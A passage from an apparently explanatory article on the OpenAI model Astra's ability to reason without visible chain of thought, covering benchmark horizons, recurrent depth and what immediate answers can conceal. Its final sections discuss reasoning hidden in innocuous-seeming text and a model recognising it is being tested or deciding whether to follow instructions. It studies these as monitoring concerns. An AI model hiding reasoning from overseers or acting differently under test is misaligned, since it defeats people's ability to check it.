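| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% | Too long to measure |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Abstract patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

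The researchers gave Astra a new system prompt instructing it to answer from immediate recall, without planning or checking. They say the prompt helped elicit immediate answers, so it could account for part of the difference from GPT-5.5, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole rise from 1% to 55%. Astra gained most on tasks with many dependent steps, including look-up chains of up to ten links, which it followed without a mistake.

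### More depth, or something else

Shortly before the release of Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, meaning it was a looped transformer. Fortune (2026) described the method as a way to use less computing power on each prompt, and wrote that part of the model's reasoning would no longer appear in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

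A twofold increase in depth could still matter a great deal. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a comparison from *Think Fast* in which open models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the horizon. If that held for Astra, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, from 3 minutes to roughly 19. This is within the range the tests suggest. However, the open models differed in other ways too, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones.

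Nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep its other recent models are, either. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that the best of them were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They say the cause of Astra's changed behaviour is unclear, but that greater depth is consistent with the public evidence. It is also unclear from Pachocki's statement whether he meant the depth behind one token or a whole response. The two would differ if Astra passed hidden states from late layers at one token to early layers at the next.

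Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, cautions that the original report may have misunderstood the technique or described a different one. Repeated layers add hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and he notes that making a model larger would have the same effect. Size, better training data or training that rewards short reasoning could all have contributed to Astra's scores. Separating these causes would require testing the same model with different numbers of loops, and OpenAI has not published any such tests.

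### What an immediate answer can hide

A horizon in human minutes measures how long a task takes people, which can differ greatly from the number of dependent steps a network needs. A person adding 64 numbers performs 63 additions one after another, while a circuit that adds pairs in parallel needs six rounds. Likewise, Astra could follow a ten-link chain one link at a time or reach the end in four rounds of doubling, and it could score perfectly either way. We could distinguish the two methods only by intervening on its hidden states.

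A model can also answer quickly by recall. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions mainly test factual knowledge, though they think the overall figure tracks reasoning well. A model that has seen many competition problems may also recognise a problem's type and know which formula to apply, while a person would spend minutes finding it.

The scores can also be too low, because models trained to reason at length rarely have to answer at once and may not show all they can do in this unusual format. The tests also don't measure reasoning that a model could hide in text that appears to be about something else. Ward and colleagues do not claim that current models hide their reasoning. They think three minutes' worth of reasoning may be enough for a model to recognise a test or decide whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for complex long-term schemes.

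Few of the questions require predicting what an action would lead to. In a chain of look-ups, each answer fixes the next step, so there are no alternatives to compare. Chess puzzles and the Tower of London, in which people rearrange coloured balls to match a pattern in as few moves as possible, come closest to planning. Astra improved greatly on both, but its horizons are about one minute for the chess puzzles and 15 seconds for the Tower of London, far below the headline figure. Even on these puzzles, a learned sense of which moves tend to work could account for some of its success, as it could for the chess networks. Neither puzzle involves chance, so the results provide little evidence about planning when an action can have several outcomes, where the theory predicts the most trouble for a network with a limited number of layers.
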